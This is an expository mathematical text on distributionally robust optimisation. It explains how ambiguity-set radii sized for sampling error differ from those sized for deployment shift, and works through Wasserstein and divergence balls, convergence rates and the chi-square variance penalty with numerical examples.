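# Ambiguity radii for sampling error and for deployment shift

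## Three distributions and the ball drawn around the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making decisions from data when the exact probability distribution behind the data is unknown. The decision might be how much stock to order or which settings to give a classifier. The ordinary approach is to pick the decision with the lowest average loss on the data. With DRO, the analyst considers a set of distributions near the data, finds each decision's highest average loss across that set, and picks the decision for which this figure is lowest. The set is usually a ball centred on the data, and its radius is the furthest a distribution in the set can be from the data.

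The idea of optimizing against a set of distributions predates the ball. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many papers a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early work mostly defined the set by such moments. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so such a set holds many implausible members even when data are plentiful. Balls around the data came into use in the 2010s. An analyst can shrink a ball until only its centre is left, which is impossible with a set defined by moments.

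The method produces a model and an upper bound on its average loss that holds for every distribution within the radius. The bound applies to next year's cases if their distribution lies inside the ball, but there is no guarantee if it lies outside. The calculation that produced the bound cannot determine whether it lies inside. That depends on how large the radius is and what it was meant to allow for.

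### Two gaps between the data and their use

Let Z denote a case, θ a decision, and ℓ(θ, Z) the loss from applying θ to Z. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected loss the error rate. Three distributions of Z matter.

- The training distribution P is the unknown distribution from which the n observed cases came.
- The empirical distribution P̂n gives each observed case weight 1/n. It is the only one of the three that the analyst can write down.
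- The deployment distribution Q is the distribution of the cases that the model meets in use. It may equal P, and often does not.

The expected loss under a distribution, written E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)] for P, is the average loss over cases from that distribution. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the θ with the lowest expected loss under P̂n, in other words the lowest average on the sample. What the user cares about is the expected loss under Q. The difference between the two splits exactly into two parts:

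E_Q[ℓ] − E_P̂n[ℓ] = (E_P[ℓ] − E_P̂n[ℓ]) + (E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ])

The first bracket is sampling error, which exists because a finite sample of n cases represents P imperfectly. Selecting θ increases this error because a decision tuned to one dataset tends to perform worse on a second, even when both come from the same distribution. The second bracket is the effect of deployment shift, meaning any difference between Q and P. It would remain even with infinitely many cases from P.

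Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, arrange these mismatches along a cycle that runs from a data source to a sample, from the sample to a decision, and from the decision to the environment where it is deployed. Overfitting arises when the sample is used in place of the source. Shift arises when the environment differs from the source, for example because an attacker manipulates the inputs or a firm applies a model to a slightly different population. The third mismatch, contaminated data, arises before the decision, when outliers or measurement errors corrupt the sample, and robust statistics addresses it.

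Blanchet and colleagues offer DRO as a response to both overfitting and shift, with the same formula for each. The shared formula is convenient, but it makes the two problems easy to confuse. *Concave Certificates* (2026) introduces the worst-case loss as a cure for overfitting and then interprets it as sensitivity to distributional shifts. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, treat the two separately. They bound how much worse ERM does in deployment than the best possible decision for Q. One part of the bound falls like 1/√n, and another is proportional to a distance between P and Q and does not depend on n.

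### The ball and the certificate

Let D(R, P̂n) be some measure of how far a candidate distribution R lies from the empirical distribution, and let ρ be the radius. The ambiguity set is the ball of all R with D(R, P̂n) ≤ ρ. For a given θ, the worst expected loss over the ball is

sup { E_R[ℓ(θ, Z)] : D(R, P̂n) ≤ ρ }

where "sup" is the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever some R attains it. DRO is the choice of the θ that makes this quantity smallest. At ρ = 0 the ball holds only P̂n and DRO becomes ERM.

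The worst expected loss, reported as an upper bound on loss, is the certificate. An analyst can compute one for the decision that DRO selects or for a model that already exists, and the second use needs no optimisation over θ. It bounds the expected loss for every member of the ball by construction, with no probability involved. The statistical claim is a further one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, ask that the certificate Ĵ and the decision θ̂ satisfy

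Prob( E_P[ℓ(θ̂, Z)] ≤ Ĵ ) ≥ 1 − β

for a small β such as 5%. The probability here runs over repeated samples of n cases from P, because both θ̂ and Ĵ change with the sample. One way to secure the property is to make the ball large enough to contain P in at least a share 1 − β of samples, since the certificate then covers P along with everything else inside. The loss on the left is the loss under P. Q appears nowhere in the statement.

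A radius sized to deliver this guarantee is a sampling radius, and it can shrink towards zero as n grows because P̂n converges to P. A shift radius, written as the same ρ in the same formula, is sized so that the ball covers deployment distributions up to a stated distance from P. Collecting more data from P is no reason to shrink it to zero.

### Three ways to measure distance

Which distributions lie within a radius of 0.1 depends on D. Most of the literature uses either f-divergences, which compare probabilities, or Wasserstein distances, which also account for how far apart the cases are.

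Take first a candidate R that lives on the observed cases and gives the i-th of them weight w_i. Its likelihood ratio at that case is n·w_i, the factor by which R raises or lowers the original weight 1/n. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of R from P̂n is the average of f over these ratios:

D_f(R, P̂n) = (1/n) Σ f(n·w_i)

If R does not change any weight, all the ratios are 1 and the divergence is 0. The chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)², so it is the mean squared change in relative weight. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(t) = t log t − t + 1, with natural logarithms, and equals Σ w_i log(n·w_i).

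The Wasserstein distance instead compares two distributions as if they were piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand to carry from each point of one pile to each point of the other. The distance is the smallest average haul length over all plans that turn the first pile into the second. The order-p version averages the p-th power of the haul length and then takes the p-th root. The version described first has p = 1, and a larger p penalises long hauls more heavily.

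For example, a courier's sample has half its deliveries at 1 km and half at 3 km, and the candidate distribution has 60% at 1 km and 40% at 3 km.

- Chi-square: the likelihood ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04.
- Kullback-Leibler: the same ratios go into 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8. The result is about 0.020.
- Wasserstein: a tenth of the deliveries must move from 3 km to 1 km. The distance is 0.1 × 2 km = 0.2 km.

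The Kullback-Leibler figure is about half the chi-square figure, as it always is for small changes in weight, so radii from different divergences are comparable only after conversion. The order of the arguments also matters, because measuring P̂n against R instead of R against P̂n gives a different number and a different ball.

If the far deliveries are at 30 km instead of 3 km, both divergences stay the same because no probability has changed, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 2.9 km. This distance is in the units of the data. For records that mix different units, such as ages and incomes, someone has to decide how many years count as much as a thousand pounds before a Wasserstein radius is meaningful.

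### What each ball can contain

Suppose every delivery in the courier's sample becomes 100 metres longer, so that the distances are 1.1 km and 3.1 km. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.1 km, but the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences are infinite, because the new distribution puts all its weight on values to which P̂n gives none. A ball of either divergence around P̂n therefore contains only reweightings of the observed cases, however large its finite radius. The most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on a single case, and has a chi-square divergence of n − 1 and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of log n. Once the radius reaches that value, the ball contains every possible reweighting, and enlarging it adds nothing. With 10,000 cases, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 9.3 is already large enough to include them all.

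If P has a density, as the distribution of a continuous measurement normally does, it cannot put all its probability on n values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball around P̂n then contains P with probability zero. A certificate from such a ball can still be valid for P, but the argument for it cannot rely on P lying inside the ball.

The restriction to observed cases does not hold for every f-divergence. Kuhn and colleagues show that it depends on how fast f grows. If f(t)/t increases without limit, as it does for chi-square and Kullback-Leibler, putting any probability on an unobserved value makes the divergence infinite. Under total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, the divergence stays finite, and a ball of radius 0.1 lets a tenth of the probability move to any values, observed or not. Many authors explicitly allow only distributions on the observed cases.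 Below, "divergence ball" means a ball whose members are reweightings of the sample.

A Wasserstein ball allows both kinds of change. It contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones, because probability can move to values that had none before. It also contains reweightings, which use up more of the radius when weight moves between cases that are farther apart. Some of the distributions in the ball are ones a user might not expect, because the radius limits the average distance moved but not the longest. A radius of 0.1 km, for example, is enough to move one delivery in 10,000 by 1,000 km. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show by example that when the loss grows as the square of the distance and nothing limits the range of possible values, the worst case over a plain Wasserstein ball can be infinite for every positive radius.

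Neither shape is better in general. A new scanner that slightly brightens every image moves every case a little, and no reweighting of the old images can reproduce that. A change in the mix of patients is a reweighting, and it may be quite small in chi-square terms but large in Wasserstein terms if the patients who become more common look very different from the rest.

### A running example

A change of mix is also the simplest kind of shift to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 3% of common cases and 23% of rare ones, and that the proportions of common and rare cases change while these error rates stay fixed.

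| | Common cases | Rare cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate within the group | 3% | 23% | |
| Share under P | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Share under Q | 80% | 20% | 7% |

Under P, the overall error is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%. Before release, a team tests the classifier on n = 10,000 cases from P and counts 500 errors, exactly 5%. In deployment, the share of rare cases doubles and the error rises to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 23% = 7%, or 700 errors in every 10,000 cases.

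The sampling gap in this example happens to be zero, but the team can't know that because it sees only the 500 errors. The whole difference of two percentage points comes from the shift, and the classifier has not got worse at anything.

Whether a divergence ball around these data could contain Q depends on how finely the team describes a case. If a case is only its group and whether the classifier got it right, there are four kinds of case. Q is then a reweighting of the data in which each rare case counts double and each common case counts eight-ninths as much as before, so a ball could contain it. If a case is a full record with continuous measurements, next year's records will be new ones, and no such ball contains Q. The choice of description doesn't change the error rates or the standard a certificate has to meet. A certified upper bound on the error must be at least 5% to be correct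 under P and at least 7% to be correct for the deployment.

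## Wasserstein radii that contain the training distribution

The most direct way to make a Wasserstein certificate valid for P is to choose a radius large enough that the ball around P̂n contains P. Since P is unknown, we can't measure its distance from P̂n. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead use a theorem from probability theory that limits how far a sample's empirical distribution is likely to be from the distribution it was drawn from.

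### The radius and its guarantee

They assume that the n cases are independent draws from P, and that P has light tails. In symbols, for some exponent a > 1,

A = E_P[exp(‖Z‖^a)] < ∞

where ‖Z‖ is the length of the case as a vector. Every distribution with a bounded range meets this condition, and so does the normal distribution. The exponential distribution just misses it, and power-law distributions, a common model for large insurance claims, miss it by a wide margin. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that heavy tails cause trouble for ordinary averaging too, since the sample average of the loss may then fail to converge to the expected loss.

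Let W be the order-1 Wasserstein distance, and let d be the dimension of a case, meaning the number of measurements in each record. The theorem comes from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For any distance r up to 1,

Prob( W(P, P̂n) ≥ r ) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n r^m), where m = max(d, 2)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on P only through a, A and d. For r above 1, the exponent a replaces m, and d = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula. The right-hand side falls exponentially as n grows, so a sample far from P quickly becomes unlikely.

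To get a radius, set the right-hand side equal to β, the failure probability that the analyst will accept. Then c₂ n r^m = log(c₁/β), and solving for r gives

ρ_n = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n) )^(1/m)

This holds once n is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂, the sample size at which the formula gives a radius of 1. For smaller samples, the exponent is 1/a instead of 1/m.

The proof that the certificate is valid takes two lines. With probability at least 1 − β, the sample is one for which W(P, P̂n) ≤ ρ_n, so P is a member of the ball. And if P is a member, its expected loss cannot exceed the largest expected loss in the ball:

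E_P[ℓ(θ̂, Z)] ≤ sup { E_R[ℓ(θ̂, Z)] : W(R, P̂n) ≤ ρ_n } = Ĵ

This argument holds however the analyst chose θ̂. Kuhn and colleagues note that the bound holds for all decisions at once and doesn't involve the complexity of the loss or of the set of decisions. An analyst can therefore search through a million models and report the certificate of the selected model at the same confidence level as if there had been only one.

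The training distribution, on the other hand, enters at every step:

- The n cases are draws from P.
- The light-tail condition is a condition on P, and its constant A is an expectation under P.
- The concentration inequality bounds the distance between P̂n and P.
- The event that has probability 1 − β is the event that the ball contains P.
- The conclusion is about the expected loss under P.

The deployment distribution Q enters at none of them, so the proof gives no probability that the ball contains Q.

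### Why the ball closes in on P

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also want their method to be consistent, meaning that as data accumulate, the certificate should converge to the lowest expected loss achievable under P, and the chosen decisions should converge to an optimal one.

The failure probability β_n can vary with the sample size n. It has to fall fast enough that β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + … is finite, but slowly enough that the radius still goes to zero. One example is β_n = exp(−√n). The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability 1, every ball from some sample size onwards contains the training distribution P.

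The next step is a lemma about the other members of the ball. Take any distribution R in a ball that contains P. By the triangle inequality,

W(P, R) ≤ W(P, P̂n) + W(P̂n, R) ≤ 2ρ_n

and the right-hand side goes to zero. So if someone picks one distribution from each ball, in any way at all, even after looking at the data, the sequence converges to P. The worst-case distributions are one such sequence. That is why the certificate ends up at the right value: its pessimism concerns distributions that are less and less different from P.

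By the same inequality, a ball that contains P excludes any fixed Q that differs from P once its radius is small enough. Suppose that next year every delivery in the courier's business is 0.3 km longer, so that W(P, Q) = 0.3 km. A ball that contains P and has a radius below 0.15 km cannot contain Q. With enough data the radius drops below 0.15 km and stays there, after which the certificate gives no guarantee for next year. The consistency theorem requires this, because a ball that always contained Q would generally keep its certificate above the optimal loss under P.

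The theorem also requires the loss to grow no faster than linearly in the distance, which rules out the squared loss that gave an infinite worst case earlier. Where the loss jumps, it must take the higher value. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example of what can go wrong without this second condition. Suppose the outcome under P is always exactly 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 for any positive outcome. A ball of any positive radius contains a distribution that puts every outcome slightly above 0, so the certificate is 1 at every sample size, although the true loss is 0.

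### How dimension slows the radius

With β fixed, the radius is proportional to n^(−1/m), so the value of more data depends heavily on d.

| Dimension of a case | Radius after 100 times the data, as a share of the old radius | Data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.22 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.63 | about 1,000 times |
| 100 | 0.95 | about 10³⁰ times |
| 784 (a 28-by-28 greyscale image) | 0.99 | about 10²³⁶ times |

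In one dimension, a hundredfold increase in data makes the radius ten times smaller, as expected for a statistical error. In a hundred dimensions, the same increase reduces it by only about 5%, so the radius is practically constant, even though the formula still gives a limit of zero as the amount of data grows.

Kuhn and colleagues describe the rate as essentially optimal, and a simple calculation shows why. Let P be uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and take 10,000 sample points. A ball of radius 0.338 in ten dimensions has a volume of about 0.00005, so balls of this size around all 10,000 points cover at most half the cube. At least half of P's probability therefore lies more than 0.338 from every sample point. Any transport plan from P to P̂n must move that probability at least this far, so W(P, P̂n) is at least 0.17 for every possible sample. With a million points,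 the same argument still gives a lower bound of 0.107. In one dimension, W(P, P̂n) is typically only about 0.003 for 10,000 uniform points.

Higher confidence, by contrast, requires only a slightly larger radius. In ten dimensions, cutting β from 5% to 0.1% raises the radius by at most 9%, because the formula takes a logarithm of β and then a tenth root.

The light-tail assumption is needed more for the confidence statement than for the rate. Fournier and Guillin's theorem on the average distance over repeated samples assumes only finite moments. As *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates it, if P has a finite moment of order greater than 2, the average order-1 distance falls like n^(−1/2) in one dimension, like n^(−1/2) times a logarithmic factor in two, and like n^(−1/d) in higher dimensions.

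The rate at which the radius shrinks also depends on the order p of the distance. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives the general rate as n^(−1/max(d, 2p)), so a containment radius in the order-2 distance falls only like n^(−1/4) even in one dimension.

When the radius ρ shrinks slowly as the sample grows, so does the margin that the certificate adds to the average loss. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance that a case moves, the worst expected loss over the ball exceeds the sample average by at most Lρ. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for a convex loss, with no limits on the values a case can take, this excess is exactly ρ times the steepest slope of the loss. In ten dimensions, a hundred times the data therefore removes only 37% of the margin.

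### Tuning the radius on the data

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend using their own formula in practice, and they give several reasons why it makes decisions too conservative. The constants c₁ and c₂ from the proof are so conservative that P lies outside the ball with probability far below β. (For explicit constants, Kuhn and colleagues refer readers to later bounds by Nicolas Fournier, published in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022).) Even when P lies outside the ball, the certificate may still be high enough. The formula also uses only the sample size and not the observed values, which a data-dependent radius could use better.

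Their advice is to set the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap. These are general techniques, and they suit different goals.

In cross-validation, the analyst splits the sample into, for example, five parts. For each candidate radius, the analyst runs DRO on four parts, computes the average loss of the resulting decision on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The analyst then chooses the radius with the lowest average loss across the held-out parts. This selects for a good decision but does not ensure that the certificate is valid. If the chosen radius is ρ = 0, the certificate is just the average loss on the sample, which tends to underestimate the expected loss of a decision selected on that same sample.

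The bootstrap can instead be used to choose a radius at which the certificate bounds the decision's true loss. The analyst draws n cases from the sample with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the original cases, and computes the robust decision and its certificate from the resample for each candidate radius. The left-out cases give an estimate of the decision's true loss. After many repetitions, the analyst takes the smallest radius at which the certificate was no lower than this estimate in at least a share 1 − β of the resamples.

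The radius can determine the certificate without affecting the decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe that in some problems, including the newsvendor's, the steepest slope of the loss is the same for every decision. If nothing restricts the range of demand, the ball then adds the same amount to the worst-case expected loss of every order quantity, so DRO chooses the same quantity as ERM at any radius. Cross-validation therefore gives no reason to prefer one radius to another.

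The proof covers the radius in the formula, not one that an analyst has tuned by looking at results. A tuned radius is still a sampling radius, because the held-out cases come from P, as the training cases do.

### Keeping P in the set by assuming more about it

The rate is slow because it comes from estimating a whole d-dimensional distribution with no knowledge of its structure. An analyst who knows something about the structure can get a faster rate with a ball that still contains the training distribution.

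Chaouach and colleagues assume that a case consists of independent components, such as disturbances that affect different robots in a team. They draw a separate Wasserstein ball around the data for each component and allow only products of one distribution from each ball. They call the resulting set a Wasserstein hyperrectangle. Each ball's radius shrinks as data accumulate, at the rate for that component's dimension. With ten independent one-dimensional components, a hundred times as much data therefore makes each radius ten times smaller, whereas a single ten-dimensional ball would keep 63% of its radius.

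The confidence levels multiply, so each of the ten balls needs a confidence of about 99.5% for the whole set to reach 95%. This requires only slightly larger radii. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because ten measurements of one patient are rarely independent, and if they aren't, the set doesn't contain P at any radius.

Linear models also allow a faster rate, because a linear prediction depends on a case only through a weighted sum of its measurements. Kuhn and colleagues report that several authors have used this to reduce the problem to one dimension and recover the rate 1/√n. For models that depend on k such sums, with k between 2 and d, they report the rate n^(−1/k).

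### Radii of order 1/√n

Most later work drops the requirement that the ball contain P, because a certificate only has to be correct about losses, and an average loss is much easier to estimate than a distribution. In the running example, the team counted 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The standard error of the 5% error rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, regardless of how many measurements each record holds.

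In one sense, 1/√n is also the right size for a sampling radius. Kuhn and colleagues summarise results by Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro on how the rate at which the radius shrinks affects the solution, under regularity conditions. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√n, the effect of the ball becomes negligible next to the sampling error, and DRO behaves like ERM. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the two effects are of the same size. If it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball affects the solution more than the noise in the data does. The containment radius in ten dimensions shrinks at the rate n^(−1/10), which is far into this last regime.

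**Profile inference.** Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy were the first to find a general rule that gives a radius of order 1/√n, and the review by Blanchet and colleagues explains it. Let θ* be the best decision under P. The rule chooses the smallest radius for which, with the chosen confidence, the ball contains at least one distribution whose best decision is θ*. The ball does not have to contain P itself.

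Estimating a mean shows how much weaker this requirement is. If the loss is the squared distance between θ and Z, the best decision under any distribution is its mean, so the ball only needs to contain some distribution with the same mean as P. The nearest such distribution is P̂n with every case shifted by the difference between the true mean and the sample mean, and its distance from P̂n is the length of that shift. For the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube and 10,000 cases, the shift is typically about 0.009, whereas the distance from P̂n to P was at least 0.17.

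In return, the analyst gets a confidence region for θ*, since the set of all decisions that are optimal for some distribution in the ball contains θ* with the stated probability. This guarantee concerns the decision and doesn't by itself imply that the certificate bounds the loss of θ̂ under P. It is also asymptotic. Gao (2020) objects in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the result holds as n goes to infinity while the dimension stays fixed, but people often turn to robust methods because their samples are small compared with the dimension.

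**A finite-sample bound with a remainder.** Gao restores a guarantee about the loss. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)] ≤ (worst expected loss over the ball) + (remainder of order 1/n)

for all decisions θ at once. The argument works through the losses and never places P in the ball. Take one fixed decision whose loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Gao assumes that P satisfies a transportation-information inequality, which for the order-1 distance reads

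W(R, P) ≤ √( τ · KL(R, P) ) for every distribution R

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and τ is a constant. This holds for some τ exactly when the tails of P are about as light as those of a normal distribution or lighter. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_P̂n[ℓ] + L √(τt/n)

The worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is the sample average loss plus Lρ, if cases can take any value and the loss attains its steepest slope far from the data. With a radius of √(τt/n), the right-hand side therefore equals the certificate.

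On the ten-dimensional cube, Gao's constants give τ = 20, so the radius for 95% confidence and 10,000 cases is about 0.077. P is at least 0.17 away from any set of 10,000 points, so it lies outside the ball of this radius for every possible sample. The certificate for the fixed decision is still valid in at least 95% of samples.

Gao covers all decisions at once by applying the bound at each point of a fine grid over them. With k parameters, the radius grows to order √(k/n), again up to logarithms, and the remainder accounts for the gaps in the grid. A more refined argument removes some or all of the dependence on dimension in certain problems. In general, though, the complexity of the set of decisions now matters, whereas it did not when the ball contained P. The loss must also be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, or, for the order-2 distance, smooth. The error count in the running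 example is neither, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the classifier's decision boundary.

Because of the small remainder, the certificate alone is not quite an upper bound. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes the remainder by showing that if the radius exceeds α/√n, for a constant α, then with high probability, for every loss in the class, the worst expected loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under P. The result also covers losses with kinks, such as those of many neural networks. Again, the ball need not contain P.

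They assume that cases come from a compact set (in ordinary vector spaces, a closed and bounded one), that the losses are continuous, and that the class of losses is not too complex. They also need the critical radius to be positive. The critical radius is the smallest value, across losses in the class, of the average cost of moving all of P's probability to the points where the loss is highest. A ball around P with at least that radius contains a distribution with all its weight on the worst points of some loss, so the certificate for that loss is its maximum.

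The constants matter as well as the rate. Le and Malick require n to exceed 16 times the square of a sum of constants, divided by the square of the critical radius, and the constants contain factors of 48 and 96. With every problem-specific quantity in the formula set to 1 to show the effect of these factors, the theorem begins to apply at about 2.6 million cases for 95% confidence. One of those quantities grows like √k for models with k parameters, so the bound still depends on the size of the problem, even though the exponent no longer depends on the dimension of the data.

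Le and Malick measure the radius as a transport cost, so the rate at which the Wasserstein radius shrinks depends on which cost is used. If the cost is the distance, the radius is an ordinary order-1 Wasserstein radius and falls like 1/√n. If the cost is the squared distance, the order-2 Wasserstein radius is the square root of their radius and falls like n^(−1/4), so 100 times as much data reduces it to 32% of its original size, rather than the 10% that a 1/√n rate would give. In profile inference with a squared cost, Blanchet and colleagues let the cost fall like 1/n, which gives an order-2 distance of order 1/√n.

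*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) keeps the radius fixed as n grows, as is usual in training against manipulated inputs. It compares the lowest worst-case loss that DRO finds with a ball around P̂n to the lowest it would find with a ball of the same radius around P. If the loss is Lipschitz in the inputs and lies between 0 and 1, then with 10,000 cases the first falls short of the second by at most 0.012 plus a term for the complexity of the model, with 95% confidence. The 0.012 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows. P need not lie in the ball around P̂n, so the result doesn't show how large a radius must be to contain P.

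## Divergence radii and the variance penalty

For a divergence ball, a few lines of algebra give a radius that produces a margin of order 1/√n. The ball contains only reweightings of the observed cases, so for a fixed decision, the worst expected loss depends on the data only through the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n on those cases. Let ℓ̄ be their average and s² their variance, (1/n) Σ (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)².

### The worst reweighting

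The chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)². Let u_i = n·w_i − 1 be the relative change that a candidate distribution makes to the weight of case i, so u_i = 0.2 means the case counts 20% more than before. The weights add up to 1, so the u_i average to zero. The chi-square divergence is the average of the u_i², and the ball of radius r contains the distributions for which this average is at most r.

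The expected loss under the candidate is

Σ w_i ℓ_i = ℓ̄ + (1/n) Σ u_i (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)

Subtracting ℓ̄ inside the last sum changes nothing because the u_i average to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now limits the sum:

(1/n) Σ u_i (ℓ_i − ℓ̄) ≤ √( (1/n) Σ u_i² ) × √( (1/n) Σ (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)² ) ≤ √r × s

Both inequalities become equalities when u_i is proportional to ℓ_i − ℓ̄ and the average of the u_i² is exactly r. That determines the weights:

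w_i = (1/n) × ( 1 + √r (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/s )

Each case gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its loss lies from the average. If none of these weights is negative, they form a distribution in the ball, and so

worst expected loss = ℓ̄ + √(r s²)

Duchi and Namkoong (2016) give this derivation in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* and build their method on the result. People call the last term a variance penalty, although it is a multiple of the standard deviation.

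The penalty can change which decision DRO selects. Suppose one delivery route has an average delay of 2.2 hours with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and another has an average of 2 hours with a standard deviation of 4 hours. With r = 0.01, the worst-case averages are 2.3 and 2.4 hours, so DRO picks the first route and ERM picks the second. Whether DRO's choices do better on new data is an empirical question. For a plain error count, the penalty never changes the choice, because a classifier with more errors on the sample also has at least as high a worst case.

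### When the weights would turn negative

The smallest weight belongs to the case with the smallest loss, ℓ_min. It stays non-negative as long as

√r × (ℓ̄ − ℓ_min) ≤ s

Beyond that point the formula relies on negative weights, which no distribution can have, and the true worst case is lower. For three cases with losses 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1 and the variance is 2/3. The formula is exact up to r = 2/3, where the weight on the case with loss 0 reaches zero and the worst case is 1.67. At r = 1 the formula gives 1.82, but the highest average for any reweighting in the ball is 1.79. At r = 2 it gives 2.15, which is more than the largest loss in the sample.

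Kuhn and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound on the worst case for every radius and any reference distribution, provided the expected absolute loss is finite. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the losses lie in a range of width M, the formula exceeds the worst case by at most M·r. They also show that when the radius shrinks like 1/n and the sample is large enough, the probability that the formula is inexact falls exponentially in n.

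For the error count in the running example, the formula holds at much larger radii than this. Each loss is 0 or 1, with average 0.05 and variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the weights stay non-negative up to r = 19. At that radius, all the weight is on the 500 errors, so the worst-case error rate is 100%.

The restriction to non-negative weights also prevents an error that can arise from minimising the formula alone. Suppose model A has losses 0 and 1 on two cases, model B has losses 1 and 1, and r = 4. The formula gives 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so minimising it would select B, although A is at least as good on both cases. The worst case over the ball is 1 for both models. More generally, raising a loss can never lower the worst case over a ball, but it can lower the sum of an average and a standard deviation.

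Minimising the formula directly is also hard. Even if the loss is convex in θ, meaning that its graph never curves downwards, its standard deviation usually isn't. Duchi and Namkoong plot the standard deviation of |θ − Z| for Z uniform on the five integers from −2 to 2. The curve has several local minima where an algorithm that moves downhill can get stuck. The worst case over the ball is a maximum of averages of convex functions, so it is convex. DRO therefore approximates a variance penalty with a problem that standard solvers can handle.

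### Other divergences

The derivation used the fact that the chi-square divergence is an average of squares. For other choices of f the identity holds approximately, and the approximation improves as the ball shrinks. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, consider any convex f that is three times differentiable near 1, with f(1) = f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 2. The condition on f′ costs nothing, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence. The condition f″(1) = 2 fixes the scale. For a ball of radius ρ/n, where ρ is a constant, they prove that

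worst expected loss = ℓ̄ + √(ρ s²/n) + ε_n/√n

where ε_n goes to zero with probability 1. The remainder is thus smaller than the penalty by a factor that vanishes as n grows. The only requirement on the losses is a finite variance under P.

This holds because every such f is approximately (t − 1)² near t = 1, and in a ball of radius ρ/n all the likelihood ratios that matter are close to 1. In the worst reweighting, the ratio for case i is about 1 + √(ρ/n) (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/s. When the variance is finite, the largest of n losses grows more slowly than √n, so even the most extreme ratio tends to 1. The result does not cover total variation, because its f has a kink at 1.

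The expansion also holds for all decisions at once, which matters because DRO minimises over them. To show this, Duchi and colleagues assume that θ lies in a closed and bounded set and that the loss changes by at most M(Z) per unit change in θ, where M(Z) has a finite second moment. The largest remainder over all θ, multiplied by √n, then still converges to zero, but now in probability.

### Computing the worst case

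The worst case over a ball is a maximum over n weights, and for most f there is no closed formula. A dual problem replaces the n weights with two numbers, λ and η. Duchi and colleagues take it from earlier work by Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors:

worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η + λρ/n + (1/n) Σ λ f\*( (ℓ_i − η)/λ ) }

Here f\*(y), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of y·t − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. The number λ penalises divergence, and η makes the weights add up to 1. For fixed λ and η, the best likelihood ratio t for each case can be found separately by maximising t(ℓ_i − η) − λf(t), whose maximum is λf\*((ℓ_i − η)/λ). Minimising over λ and η then gives the same value as the original problem.

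For the chi-square divergence, f\*(y) = y + y²/4 when y ≥ −2, and f\*(y) = −1 below that. If every case is in the upper range, the expression to minimise is

ℓ̄ + λρ/n + (1/n) Σ (ℓ_i − η)²/(4λ)

The best η is ℓ̄, and the best λ is then s/(2√(ρ/n)). Substituting both gives ℓ̄ + √(ρ s²/n) again. Cases in the lower range are those whose weight has reached zero. Since y + y²/4 is never below f\*(y), using it for all cases cannot lower the result. Kuhn and colleagues use this to prove that the variance formula is an upper bound.

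In the chi-square case λ can also be eliminated, and the problem becomes a search over one number. With r = ρ/n,

worst expected loss = min over η of { η + √(1 + r) × √( (1/n) Σ max(ℓ_i − η, 0)² ) }

For losses 0, 1 and 2 with r = 1, the minimum is 1.79, at η ≈ 0.63. The loss of 0 is below η, so it contributes nothing.

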